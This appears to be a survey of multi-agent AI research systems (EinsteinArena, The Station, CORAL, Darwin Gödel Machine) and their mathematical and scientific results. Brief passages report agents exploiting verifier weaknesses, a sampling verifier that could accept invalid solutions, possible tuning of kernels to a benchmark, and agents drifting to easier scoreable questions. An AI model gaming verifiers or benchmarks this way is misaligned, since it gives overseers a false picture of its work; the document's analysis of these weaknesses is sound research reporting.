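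1. An agent called Gradient found an arrangement with an overlap score of 0.156. Several others, including CHRONOS, polished it with little success.
2. On 8 April, alpha_omega_agents submitted a different arrangement that scored 0.0119. Over the following hours, agents repeatedly overtook one another as they refined it and reduced the overlap by many orders of magnitude.
3. KawaiiCorgi, starting from this arrangement, replaced the score with one that was easier to minimise. It scaled the vectors so that touching pairs should have an inner product of 2, then minimised the sum of $(c_i\cdot c_j-2)^2$ with LSQR, a standard least-squares algorithm. The overlap fell from about $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-50}$.
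4. KawaiiCorgi noticed that most inner products were now almost whole numbers, such as −2, 0 or 1. It snapped the values to integers, and the overlap became exactly 0.

Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) reports that the site's staff had to rewrite the verifier overnight during this race, and that it now calculates with 80 digits. Integer coordinates avoid rounding errors altogether. For example, (2, 0, 0, 0, …) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, …) both have a squared length of 4. Their inner product is 2, exactly half that, so the spheres touch without overlapping. Together AI's post credits several agents with the final step, while the later paper credits only KawaiiCorgi.

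Agents on the open forum found an arrangement of 594 spheres, one more than AlphaEvolve had. For the other ten spheres, Bianchi and colleagues write that "we had agents build on their result", which suggests that the platform's builders directed this stage. These agents reached 600 fairly easily using existing methods. One agent then compared all the arrangements from 594 to 600 and found that they shared 496 vectors.

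At the same scale, where every vector has a squared length of 4, inner products can be at most 2. Of the shared vectors, 16 have a single entry of ±2, and 480 have four entries of ±1. To get past 600, the agent stopped requiring whole numbers in the last three coordinates and used tilted axes there, such as $u=\tfrac13(2,1,2)$. Most of the new vectors have ±1 in two of the first eight coordinates and $\pm\sqrt2\,u$ in the last three. When a shared vector also has an entry in the last three coordinates, its inner product with one of these new vectors is at most

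$$1+\sqrt2\cdot\tfrac23\approx 1.943$$

With ordinary axes, the $\tfrac23$ would be 1 and the product could reach 2.414, which would mean an overlap. The tilted axes allow 96 of these vectors and 12 of another kind, giving a total of $496+96+12=604$. Mathematicians can check this construction by hand, without relying on EinsteinArena's verifier.

The record of 604 still stood in September 2026. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) and *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) both list it. The multi-agent system described in the second paper set records in 19 other dimensions but not this one. That paper also notes that The Station, a simulated research community, later reported exact 604-point arrangements. More spheres may fit, since mathematicians have only ruled out numbers above 868.

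### Eleven records of very different sizes

By May 2026, agents had beaten the previous best score on 11 of the site's 15 active problems. These six show the range.

| Problem | Previous best | EinsteinArena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem (higher is better) | 0.92129 | 0.99490 | 8.0% |
| Flat polynomials (lower is better) | 1.34093 | 1.28093 | 4.5% |
| Kissing number in dimension 11 (higher) | 593 | 604 | 1.9% |
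| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9626 | 0.17% |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380876 | 0.380871 | 0.001% |
| Tammes problem, spreading 50 points over a sphere (higher) | 0.5134719 | 0.5134721 | 0.00004% |

The largest percentage improvement, on the prime number problem, isn't the most impressive result, because humans already had much better solutions than AlphaEvolve's. Bianchi and colleagues selected the problem partly for that reason. Beating AlphaEvolve on it doesn't show that the agents beat humans, although the paper's abstract says they did on all 11 problems. The Erdős result was a record when agents found it, but another system, SimpleTES, had reached 0.380868 by the time of the paper.

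Together AI had also counted 11 records in April, but only nine problems appear on both lists. Neither the paper nor the post gives the total number of agents on the site, though Together AI reports 17 agents and 18 solutions for the second autocorrelation problem. The site doesn't store rejected submissions or those that fail to improve on an agent's own best score, so nobody can calculate how many attempts each record took.

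### Did collaboration cause the gains?

Zou said in his talk that no single agent, whether running GPT-5.5 or a Claude model, could have solved the kissing problem. AI Engineer notes that he presented no controlled comparison separating the effect of collaboration from that of total computation. Bianchi and colleagues don't report one either. AlphaEvolve's result of 593 can't serve as the baseline because AlphaEvolve used different models and a different budget.

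There is good evidence that agents used each other's work. After 8 April, the leading submissions from three agents kept the pattern of 17,088 critical pairs that alpha_omega_agents had introduced. KawaiiCorgi then added its own method. This is a much clearer case of influence than anything researchers found on Moltbook, where votes had little effect on what agents wrote next. But alpha_omega_agents might have reached a valid solution alone with a few more days and the computing power the others used.

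The family trees in the paper are weaker evidence. The researchers described each kissing submission with 140 numbers and measured the distance $d$ between submissions. If $D$ is the median distance, the similarity is

$$s=e^{-d/D}$$

Each submission's parent is the earlier submission most similar to it. If another agent wrote the parent, the similarity must be at least 0.48, a cutoff the researchers chose by hand. This allows distances up to $0.73D$, so the two submissions need to be only 27% closer than the median pair. Two agents that found similar arrangements independently would also appear as parent and child.

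The second autocorrelation problem shows how hard it is to separate the effects of collaboration from those of computation. Agents look for a function, stored as a list of step heights, that makes a certain ratio $A/B$ as large as possible. Several agents adopted Dinkelbach's method, which sets $\lambda$ to the current ratio and searches for a function that makes $A-\lambda B$ positive. Since $B$ is positive, any such function has a ratio above $\lambda$.

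The agents also used more steps than earlier systems, which had used 50,000. Together AI's own agent used 100,000. JSAgent reached 0.962214 with 100,000 steps, and ClaudeExplorer refined the previous solution with 400,000 to reach 0.962643. ClaudeExplorer benefited from a good starting point, but finer steps also leave more room for improvement and take more computation, so sharing can't account for all of the higher score.

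Humans also contributed. In *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems*, Kang (2026) describes running a team of AI agents on this problem. Together AI says that the student behind ClaudeExplorer gave advice while Claude wrote the code. One name on the leaderboard can therefore represent a human and several agents, so it is hard to tell which results came from a single agent.

On the Erdős problem, sharing had produced no further gain by April. Together AI's internal agents had set the record, and their solution was public. More than ten agents then submitted 22 constructions and opened 37 discussion threads, but none beat the record. This doesn't show that sharing was useless, because the record may already have been close to the best possible value.

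Researchers could run isolated agents on the same total budget. They could also start some of these agents from the alpha_omega_agents arrangement to test whether the work after that breakthrough needed a group.

### What the leaderboard rewards

A public leaderboard can make agents converge on the same approach. Before 8 April, several agents kept making small improvements to Gradient's arrangement, but none came near a valid solution. After alpha_omega_agents found a better arrangement, convergence helped because the other agents quickly switched to it. Bianchi and colleagues worry that rankings may favour quick gains in score over ideas that take longer to produce results, but they haven't tested this by hiding the leaderboard from some agents.

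The storage rule probably makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent whose best score is 0.156 tries a completely different arrangement that scores 0.3 but would eventually reach 0. The leaderboard won't show the new arrangement, and the database won't keep it. Other agents will hear about it only if its author describes it on the discussion board.

Agents also find weaknesses in the verifiers. The builders say they often had to strengthen the verifiers against invalid solutions, numerical instability and overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the computer to store correctly. They don't say how often agents exploited such weaknesses deliberately. Publishing the verifiers' code makes loopholes easier to find, but it also lets outsiders check whether a winning solution depends on one.

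The verifier for the prime number problem may still accept invalid solutions. A solution must satisfy an inequality for every $x\ge1$, but the verifier tests only 10 million random values of $x$, up to ten times the largest whole number the solution uses. The quantity it checks is constant between consecutive whole numbers. If the largest number in the solution is a million, there are about 10 million of these intervals, and random sampling will miss about $e^{-1}\approx37\%$ of them. A solution that violates the inequality in only a few intervals could therefore pass, so a high score on this problem is weaker evidence than the 604-sphere result.

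Together AI has since used the same design to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on AI chips. Zou reports that some now run more than twice as fast and that the company uses them in its own products, which gives it a commercial reason to promote the approach. The speedups also show that the design can work outside mathematics. However, a kernel's speed depends on the hardware and the size of its input, so agents could tune a kernel to the benchmark without making it faster elsewhere.

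## The Station, a simulated research community

The Station has its own population of agents, whereas EinsteinArena relies on agents from outside users. The Station's agents live for a limited time, run experiments, write papers for one another and leave their notes to successors. Wenyu Du of the University of Hong Kong and Stephen Chung of the University of Cambridge built it to find out whether agents can do research when no manager tells them what to try next. They tested it in November 2025 on problems that a program could score, and by October 2026 they were giving it research questions that have no score.

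### Rooms and lineages

*The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) describes a text world divided into rooms. Each tool works only in a particular room, but an agent can move through several rooms in one reply. Time passes in ticks, and a tick ends once every agent has received one message from the environment and answered it.

| Room | What agents do there |
|---|---|
| Research Counter | Read the task, run experiments, look at other agents' results |
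| Archive Room | Read papers and submit their own |
| Private Memory Room | Keep notes for themselves and their successors |
| Public Memory Room | Discuss research on a permanent forum |
| Mail Room | Write to particular agents |
| Common Room | Chat with whoever is there, in messages that soon disappear |
| Reflection Chamber | Think about one subject over several uninterrupted turns |

A reviewer agent outside the simulation decides which papers enter the archive. It looks for extensive experiments and rejects papers whose claims are too general or that repeat earlier ones. Some agents had a paper rejected several times before the reviewer accepted it.

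A lineage is a series of agents that run on the same model and share a name and a set of private notes, which each agent leaves to the next. The steps below follow an imaginary agent whose predecessor, Noesis II, has just left. They follow the rules that *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) sets out for the latest version of the Station.

1. The software starts a new agent on the same model. The agent could found its own lineage, but it takes over this one and becomes Noesis III. It receives the notes of Noesis I and II and a description of its research role, which Noesis II wrote.
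2. For 20 ticks it works in isolation. It can run experiments and read its ancestors' notes, but it can't see the archive or exchange messages.
3. At the age of 20 ticks it becomes "mature", and the shared rooms open. It reads other agents' papers and commits itself to one research direction for at least 60 ticks.
4. It describes each experiment in plain language to a coding assistant, which writes and runs the code and sends back a report. If its dialogue approaches about 300,000 tokens, it writes a summary and carries on from that.
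5. It writes up its results and submits them to the reviewer.
6. From the age of 90 ticks it may leave, and at 150 it must. Its notes go to whichever agent becomes Noesis IV.

The isolation is meant to stop newcomers from adopting the dominant approach, as several agents on EinsteinArena did, before they have tried anything else. In the Station's first version, it lasted 50 ticks, and agents could live for up to 300 ticks.

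No agent assigns the work, but the designers influence it through the rules. In the first version, if the best score had not improved for about 100 ticks, the software told all the agents to abandon the leading method and look for a simpler starting point.

### The first benchmarks

For the 2025 experiments, Chung and Du ran four agents on Gemini 2.5 models and one on GPT-5. The agents beat the previous best result on all five tasks Chung and Du report, one of which had two sizes.

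| Task | Station | Previous best |
|---|---|---|
| Packing 32 circles into a square (sum of radii) | 2.93957 | 2.93794, AlphaEvolve |
| Packing 26 circles | 2.63598 | 2.63586, AlphaEvolve |
| Combining cell data from different batches (score) | 0.5877 | 0.5867, LLM-Tree-Search |
| Predicting brain activity in zebrafish (error, lower is better) | 0.02637 | 0.02662, LLM-Tree-Search |
| Predicting properties of RNA sequences | 66.3% | 63.4%, Lyra |
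| Solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 94.9% | 91.1%, DRC |

The Station beat AlphaEvolve by only 0.06% and 0.005%, and it used newer models, including GPT-5. The records of how its agents reached these results are more informative than the margins.

#### How one lineage combined two others

In the circle task, agents place circles in a square with sides of length 1 and try to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. If the centres are fixed, this is fairly easy. Circles $i$ and $j$ don't overlap as long as

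$$r_i + r_j \le d_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between their centres. All such conditions are linear in the radii, and computers solve linear problems of this size very quickly. The difficulty is that the centres can move too. A lineage called Verity dealt with this by solving a series of linear problems, each of which approximates the real one. Another lineage, Cognito, had a framework that started many searches at once and refined the most promising.

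An agent called Praxis III left a letter advising its successor to explore Verity's approach and reproduce Cognito's framework. Praxis IV found Verity's paper in the archive, rebuilt the method, and used it to replace the optimiser in Cognito's framework. The final program runs 1,024 short searches from random starting points and then refines the best 32.

Here the letter and the archive clearly shaped what the next agent did. Chung and Du acknowledge that both techniques were already established, and say the novelty is in using a single optimiser for both phases.

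#### A new method for cell data

Biologists can measure which genes are active in thousands of individual cells. Batches of data from different laboratories or machines differ for technical reasons, and a method that combines them must remove those differences without erasing the real ones between cell types. One common approach links each cell to similar cells, including some from other batches. Too few links across batches leave the technical differences in place, while too many merge rare cell types into common ones.

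The Station's method sets a separate quota for every cell. In an invented example where each cell gets 15 links, a cell in a crowded region might have to make ten of them to other batches, while a cell in a sparse region, which could belong to a rare type, would have to make only three. Researchers already used local density to find clusters, but Chung and Du know of no earlier method that used it to decide how much to mix batches.

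The idea came from Praxis II, a GPT-5 agent in a different run from the circle-packing Praxis. After getting stuck, it read in Praxis I's notes that treating all data points alike could harm results. At tick 353 it used the public forum to propose density-based quotas, and 13 ticks later it had the best score. Its code was still part of the final method at tick 1,467, long after Praxis II must have left.

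This is better evidence of accumulation than TerraLingua's chains of texts, because the later methods scored higher. The improvement over outside methods is less certain. The Station's overall lead of 0.001 comes entirely from two mouse datasets, where it scored 0.6451 against 0.6128 for LLM-Tree-Search, a Google system that improves programs by searching a tree of variants. On the four human datasets it scored slightly lower, 0.5589 against 0.5737. But the Station ran fewer than 5,000 evaluations, while the Google system needed at least 130,000.

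Mail contributed to the zebrafish result. Episteme I and Ariadne I wrote to each other around tick 70 about which frequencies their trained networks had picked up. After several failed attempts to use this information, Episteme I asked at tick 155 whether the raw data was the problem, then switched to predicting frequencies instead of raw activity.

In Sokoban, the agents' network repeated an internal step four times for each move, much as the earlier record holder, DRC, does. Chung and Du hadn't given them DRC's design. The agents may have worked it out, but it was probably also in the models' training data.

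In all of these tasks, the agents could judge an idea by its numerical score. *PhysStation*, a later system that adapts the approach to physics, argues that comparing scores isn't enough in a field where formal laws rule out some answers. Its designers build those laws into the tools the agents use.

### From constructions to proofs

Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, applied the Station to mathematics, using 12 construction problems from AlphaEvolve's catalogue and two further case studies. The agents again came from different model families and had no coordinator. During periodic holidays, they put their work aside and received random prompts meant to encourage open-ended thought.

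They obtained new results on five problems, including a family of finite-field Kakeya sets. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements, and a Kakeya set contains a full line in every possible direction. The aim is to use as few points as possible. Take a 3-by-3 grid whose opposite edges connect, so that a line leaving one side comes back on the other. It has nine points and four directions, and every line has three points. The four lines through the point (0,0) cover all nine points. But these four, also one in each direction, cover only seven:

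- (0,0), (1,0), (2,0)
- (0,0), (0,1), (0,2)
- (0,1), (1,2), (2,0)
- (0,1), (1,0), (2,2)

In three dimensions, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

points for every prime $p$ that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For $p=5$ this is 53 of the 125 points. A program can check the case $p=5$ by listing the points, but it can't check infinitely many primes in this way, so a family needs a proof. The researchers who worked with AlphaEvolve used a second AI system, Deep Think, to prove formulas for the sizes of its sets. The Station's agents produced theorems and explanations along with their constructions, and Wesley considers this important because other mathematicians can build on them more easily.

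Proof matters even more for Erdős's minimum-overlap problem. The aim is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two groups of equal size so that, when each number in the second group is subtracted from each number in the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give each difference only once. The question is how small this count can be, as a fraction of $n$, when $n$ is very large.

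EinsteinArena's agents worked on the upper bound for this problem, since any good split shows that the answer is at most some value. The Station's agents improved the lower bound, the value that no split can go below. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) lists a lower bound of 0.379005 from 2022 and its own bound of 0.37912, both close to EinsteinArena's upper bound of about 0.3809. Wesley describes the Station's improvement on earlier work as substantial.

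The agents also found new exact kissing arrangements in dimension 11 that match the record of 604 spheres that Bianchi and colleagues had reported. Two other results were records, one for packing thin needles that point in many directions into the smallest possible area, and one for how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop changing sign.

In a separate result, the agents also discovered new infinite families for Book Ramsey numbers. In a network of points, a "book" is a set of triangles that share one side. If every pair of points has a red or blue link, a large enough network must contain a red book of one chosen size or a blue book of another. The Ramsey number is the smallest number of points that guarantees this.

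The agents found nothing new on at least eight of the 14 problems. AlphaEvolve's catalogue dates from November 2025, so newer models may account for some of the progress on the other problems. Wesley has released the agents' full dialogues, so outsiders can trace which agent contributed what.

### Rediscovering withheld findings

Much of science can't be checked the way a mathematical proof can. An explanation of how a neural network works, for example, can be accurate but of no interest to researchers. To measure progress on such questions, Du and Chung chose three recent papers selected for talks at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave the agents each paper's question and any models and tools needed to study it, but withheld the findings.

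- **Planning** asks whether a network that has learned to play a box-pushing puzzle makes plans internally, although nobody built in a planning procedure.
- **Low-rank structure** asks whether a language model's outputs follow a simpler pattern than they seem to, so that its outputs for one text can be predicted by combining its outputs for others.
- **Temporal representations** asks how recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, remember it and later forget it.

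Before any run, Du and Chung split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items. They ran each task three times, using three agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Each run lasted 300 ticks, and the agents had no internet access or human help. After each run, a separate GPT-5.5 agent used the records to write three reports of about 8,000 words each, and a GPT-5.5 evaluator scored each report three times. An item counted only if the report stated the finding and supported it with evidence.

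The researchers compared the Station with two systems that organise research centrally. In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, one root agent assigns tasks to other agents. AI Scientist-v2 searches a tree of possible experiments in four fixed stages. The researchers ran three versions of it, each on a different model.

| Task | Items | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
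| Planning | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Low-rank structure | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Temporal representations | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The Station was much better at making initial observations than at reaching findings that built on them. On the low-rank task, it recovered all the items about the basic pattern and 92.6% of those about relations that carry over from one text to another, but only 18.5% of those about using them to predict or generate text. On the planning task, it found nearly all the internal signals that represent future moves, but only about 60% of the items on how the network builds its plans and how a researcher can change them. For example, the agents missed that the network plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

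#### How far to trust the scores

One of the planning paper's authors checked six reports without knowing which system had produced them or how the evaluator had scored them, and agreed with the evaluator on 64 of 66 judgements. The evaluator was therefore not grossly unreliable on this task, but nobody made the same check on the other two tasks.

Some models may have seen the findings in training, since their knowledge ends between January 2025 and January 2026 and the planning paper came out in April 2025. But the centralised systems used the same models and recovered little, as did models that the researchers asked directly for the answer. Using questions that nobody has published on would avoid this problem.

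Chung is a co-author of the planning paper, so he knew its results when he and Du prepared the task. This probably didn't matter much, because all the systems received the same question and materials, and the Station did almost as well on the low-rank paper, which neither he nor Du wrote.

### The Supervisor and Meta Reflection

Without a score, an agent can drop a hard question for an easier one and justify the easier one as important. Du and Chung compare this to the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where the light is good instead of where the answer is likely to be. They added two mechanisms to counter it.

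The Supervisor is an ordinary GPT agent that takes on this role after publishing a paper. From then on it can't run experiments or publish. Every mature agent sends it a proposal that must explain why a human researcher would care about the work. The Supervisor holds the agent to that proposal for at least 60 ticks. Its instructions are to reject almost every request to change direction before then, and never to suggest directions of its own.

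Meta Reflection happens every 50 ticks. For three turns, GPT-5.5 replaces the agent's usual model and writes as an outside human expert reviewing the agent's work. The software picks the topic at random from a list that includes overclaiming, following trends, giving up too soon and chasing trivial rewards. In one planning run, an agent had been studying how the puzzle network tracks walls, which never move. The reviewer pointed out that this had little to do with planning, and the agent then applied the same analysis to the boxes.

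When Du and Chung removed both mechanisms, the score on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. It fell most on experiments that changed the network's plans. These experiments depend on earlier findings about where the plans are stored. The average project also shortened from 67.0 to 55.5 ticks, as one would expect without an official who forbids early changes.

Du and Chung also report that 71.7% of 92 reflections led to experiments that deepened or tested the agent's current direction. Without the corresponding figure for ordinary stretches of work, it's hard to know whether reflection made such experiments more common.

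The experiment removed both mechanisms at once, so it can't show which of them helped. Removing them also gave the reduced version an extra researcher, because the only GPT-5.5 agent in each run normally stops doing research when it becomes Supervisor. The reduced version also lost GPT-5.5's regular reviews of work by Gemini and Claude agents, so part of the benefit of Meta Reflection may simply come from a second opinion by a different model.

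### Was decentralisation responsible?

Even without the two mechanisms, the Station reached 57.9% on the planning task, three times the best result of a centralised system. The systems differed in several ways besides whether agents chose their own directions, so Du and Chung don't conclude that this freedom leads to better research.

They matched the systems by the total running time of their experiments. The Station used an average of 44 hours on planning, 18 on low-rank structure and 64 on temporal representations, and each rival continued until it had used at least as much. This leaves out how much text the models produced while planning and interpreting the experiments. The appendix reports output tokens, in millions:

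| System | Average recovery | Planning | Low-rank | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, 300 ticks | 62.7% | 7.5–9.0 | 5.8–11.0 | 6.5–7.7 |
| Station, first 100 ticks | 61.2% | 3.2–3.5 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.8–2.9 |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 15.4% | 3.3–4.3 | 3.2–4.3 | 1.8–2.3 |
| AI Scientist-v2, all versions | 14.4–20.6% | 5.3–10.8 | 7.8–48.6 | 31.5–60.7 |

Over a full run, the Station produced at least about twice as much text as Codex Multiagent-v2. But after 100 ticks, it had produced roughly the same amount as Codex on two of the tasks, used much less experiment time, and already recovered 61.2% of the findings. AI Scientist-v2 usually wrote far more than the Station but recovered far fewer findings. A larger budget of output tokens or experiment time therefore doesn't explain the gap. The table doesn't count input tokens, which could be numerous when six agents work through long dialogues.

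The mix of models could explain some of the difference. The Station combined three models, while Codex Multiagent-v2 and each version of AI Scientist-v2 ran on one, and their software didn't allow different models to share a role. A weakness in one model's judgement may matter less when agents on other models are working on the same question.

Independent attempts are another possible cause. On the planning task, the centralised systems often chose an unsuitable signal to look for early on, and their later experiments suffered. Suppose that each agent has a one-in-three chance of choosing well. If six agents choose separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is

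$$1-\left(\tfrac23\right)^6\approx 91\%$$

Isolation during the Station's first 20 ticks makes such separate choices more likely. This would be an advantage of decentralisation, but the agents wouldn't need to talk, read each other's papers or form lineages to get it. Six isolated agents and someone to combine their reports might do nearly as well.

The results after 100 ticks also suggest that inheritance contributed little. Founding agents can't leave until they are 90 ticks old, so at most a few successors could have started by then, and those would still have been in isolation. Nearly all the recovered findings therefore came from the first generation. Later generations may have discovered things that weren't on the list, but on these three tasks the lineages contributed nothing comparable to Praxis I's notes for the cell-data method, which developed over almost 1,500 ticks.

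Researchers could separate these causes by running the Station with six agents on one model, without the archive and mail, and with all the agents isolated until the end. Du and Chung's study already took 50 runs and more than 3,400 hours of experiments, which probably explains why they left such comparisons for later.

### Two questions without an answer key

Du and Chung also ran the Station once on each of two questions, without choosing a paper to compare it with. They looked through the results themselves for anything interesting, so these are the best findings rather than typical ones.

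#### Subliminal learning

A language model with a preference for cats can pass it on to another model through training data that contains only numbers. Researchers call this subliminal learning. With a technique called LoRA, the second model learns a small adjustment to each layer instead of retraining all its weights. A number called the rank limits how complex the adjustment can be.

The agents found that the preference transferred best at a medium rank and weakened at high ranks, and that a few components of the adjustment accounted for most of the preference. Todd Nief and colleagues had independently found both results, in a paper that came out after the models' knowledge cutoff.

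The agents then restored the preference at a high rank by training only the early layers. The untrained model chose cats in 5.7% of its answers. The share was 4.4% after training all 28 layers and 30.2% after training only the first 14. Du and Chung repeated the experiment with eagles, owls, bears and dragonflies, and training only the early layers worked better than training all of them every time, though the preference for dragonflies reached only about 5%. As far as they know, this finding is new.

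Its explanation is less settled, because Lawrence Feng later showed that the failure at high ranks disappears with enough training data and a learning rate tuned to each rank. The agents may therefore have fixed a problem that better training settings would have prevented.

#### Visual hallucinations

The other question was why models that interpret images describe things that aren't there. The agents proposed halving the output of one component in each of the model's last two layers while it processes the prompt. They reasoned that these layers favour what usually appears in text over what is in the image. Yichen Guo and colleagues independently arrived at much the same method and explanation.

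On the agents' 40 examples, the change raised correct answers from 28 to 35, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. When Du and Chung tried it on 1,000 other examples, the same model improved by only 0.8 points, from 88.4% to 89.2%. Three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 points. The method seems to work, but the agents' small sample exaggerated its effect on the model they studied. A milder reduction, to 75% of the original output, worked slightly better, while a reduction to 25% made the model worse than with no reduction.

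### A preference for easy questions

Comparing proposals with a list of withheld findings misses good ideas that the original researchers didn't have, so Du and Chung asked one author of the planning paper to rate the 24 agent proposals that didn't overlap with it. The author gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, and commented that they focused on minor details and that resolving these would give little insight into the main question. This is one person's opinion of work related to their own paper. Still, every proposal had to explain why human researchers would find it worthwhile, and most of these explanations failed to convince the expert.

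For the temporal task, the withheld paper explains how networks represent and forget information, and in particular how nonlinear networks, which can respond abruptly to small changes, suddenly discard information that is no longer needed. The agents often tried instead to improve the networks' memory when capacity was limited. This work gave them a score to improve and had some scientific value, so neither the Supervisor nor Meta Reflection had much reason to stop it. The agents recovered only 7.4% of the items on nonlinear networks, down from 25.9% after 100 ticks, though the figure varied so much between runs that the decline may be chance.

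A much larger community showed a similar preference. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 agents that each led a study over 12 weeks. Humans chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and methods. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour and clarity. However, only 20% of them introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. When left to themselves, the agents tended to study small models and slight variations on existing benchmarks.

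Their reviewers missed errors in the code behind a manuscript when they saw only its text. An agent-run journal that one of the laboratories set up in the final week caught such errors by running the code. The Station may have the same weakness, because its reviewer judges the paper it receives. An agent that misreads a faulty experiment could still publish a convincing account of it, and later agents would find that account in the archive.

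## CORAL and other systems in which agents improve through shared experience

The Station's agents inherited notes and papers, but their models and scaffolds stayed the same. Other systems are designed to improve the agents themselves, and their builders use "self-improvement" for three different results. An agent asked to speed up a slow program might find a faster version (a better solution), rewrite its own editing tool to reduce mistakes (a better scaffold), or train on records of its work to change its weights (a better model). The faster program won't help the agent repair a website the next day, but a better editing tool or model might.

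*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that share notes while they look for better solutions. The agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) build better scaffolds. None of the three systems changes a model's weights.

### How CORAL works

In systems such as AlphaEvolve, a fixed procedure chooses which earlier solutions to show the model, the model writes a variation, and a program scores it. CORAL instead uses agents that run for hours and decide for themselves what to read, when to test an idea and what to record.

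1. An agent reads the task and looks through three shared folders. They hold past attempts with their scores, notes, and "skills", which are reusable procedures that often include scripts.
2. It edits its own copy of the program and can test it privately.
3. It submits the program with a short explanation. The scaffold runs a scorer whose code the agents can't see, and saves the result where every agent can read it.
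4. The agent writes down what it learned, then continues from its own version or from any other agent's attempt.

The agents have no manager or assigned roles, and they coordinate almost entirely through the folders. To keep them from getting stuck or forgetting to take notes, the scaffold interrupts them with prompts that Qu and colleagues call heartbeats. After every evaluation, the scaffold prompts the agent to reflect on what worked and why. After every ten evaluations across the group, it prompts for a summary of the notes, including contradictions and open questions. If an agent goes five evaluations without improving, the scaffold prompts it to try something fundamentally different.

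Agents can pass on suggestions and warnings in notes. In one task, agents tried to reduce the number of cycles a program needs on a simulated processor, which can do six vector operations (each on eight numbers) and twelve ordinary ones per cycle. One agent cut the total from 1,187 cycles to 1,181 by moving some work from vector operations to ordinary ones. It noted that the remaining 6,944 vector operations would still need at least 1,158 cycles, while the 12,544 ordinary ones needed only 1,046. It therefore suggested moving more work the same way. It also warned that a similar change elsewhere had made the program slower, so any agent that read the note could skip that experiment.

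### One agent and four

Qu and colleagues first compared a single CORAL agent with three evolutionary search systems on six mathematical tasks and five computer systems tasks, such as scheduling database transactions. All ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same starting programs. CORAL had the best final score on all 11 tasks and beat the previous record on eight. It typically needed 5 to 20 evaluations, compared with 60 to 100 for the others. These counts somewhat understate CORAL's testing, because its agents could also run private tests that didn't count as evaluations.

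The processor task, which Anthropic had published as a test for job applicants, was harder. The original program took 147,734 cycles.

| System | Evaluations | Evaluations that improved the best score | Best result, in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | | | 1,363 |
| OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search system | 363 | 12 (3%) | 2,740 |
| CORAL, one agent | 56 | 24 (43%) | 1,350 |
| CORAL, four agents | 596 | 54 (9%) | 1,103 |

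Four agents beat one by 18%, but they made more than ten times as many evaluations. Qu and colleagues argue that extra computation isn't the whole explanation, since the single agent improved more often per evaluation. This argument is weak, because improvements become rarer in almost any search once the easy ones are gone. The stopping rule probably favoured the group too. A run ended after 100 evaluations or two hours without improvement. The single agent made only 56 evaluations in all, so the two-hour limit presumably stopped it, and four agents can try many more ideas in that time.

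A better test compared the group with the best of four agents working separately. The group won on all three tasks tested: the processor task, transaction scheduling, and a puzzle about packing irregular shapes into a grid. This is fairly good evidence that sharing helped. But if each separate agent made about 56 evaluations on the processor task, the four made about 224 in total, fewer than half of the group's 596. Sharing may have kept the group improving for so long, or the group may have won simply because it searched more.

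The agents used each other's work. On the processor task, 36% of attempts started from another agent's version, and those attempts produced 66% of the new records. The second figure is less striking than it looks, because an agent that starts from the best version will usually be starting from another agent's work. If four agents hold the record equally often, the best version belongs to another agent three-quarters of the time.

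Qu and colleagues also removed the notes and skills. Without them, the processor program took 1,601 cycles instead of 1,350, and scores on the other two tasks fell by about 3–4%. These agents worked alone, so the experiment shows the value of keeping notes rather than sharing them. Notes also mattered less on the standard tasks, where agents wrote just one note or skill for about every 20 attempts.

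The choice of model made a large difference. When Qu and colleagues ran the 11 standard tasks on MiniMax M2.5, an open model, four agents outperformed a single agent on every task, by 0.15% to 21%. But the four agents matched the previous record on only three tasks and never beat it, whereas a single agent on Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten it on eight.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

CORAL's agents can save scripts and adjust their own heartbeats, but most of their scaffold is fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which came a year earlier, improves the scaffold itself. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for a coding agent, so Zhang and colleagues test each change on a benchmark instead.

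The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy then tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more and joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in real Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, which has shorter tasks in several languages. The first agent could edit a file only by replacing the whole file. Its descendants learned to view selected lines and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task, and another model chose the best one.

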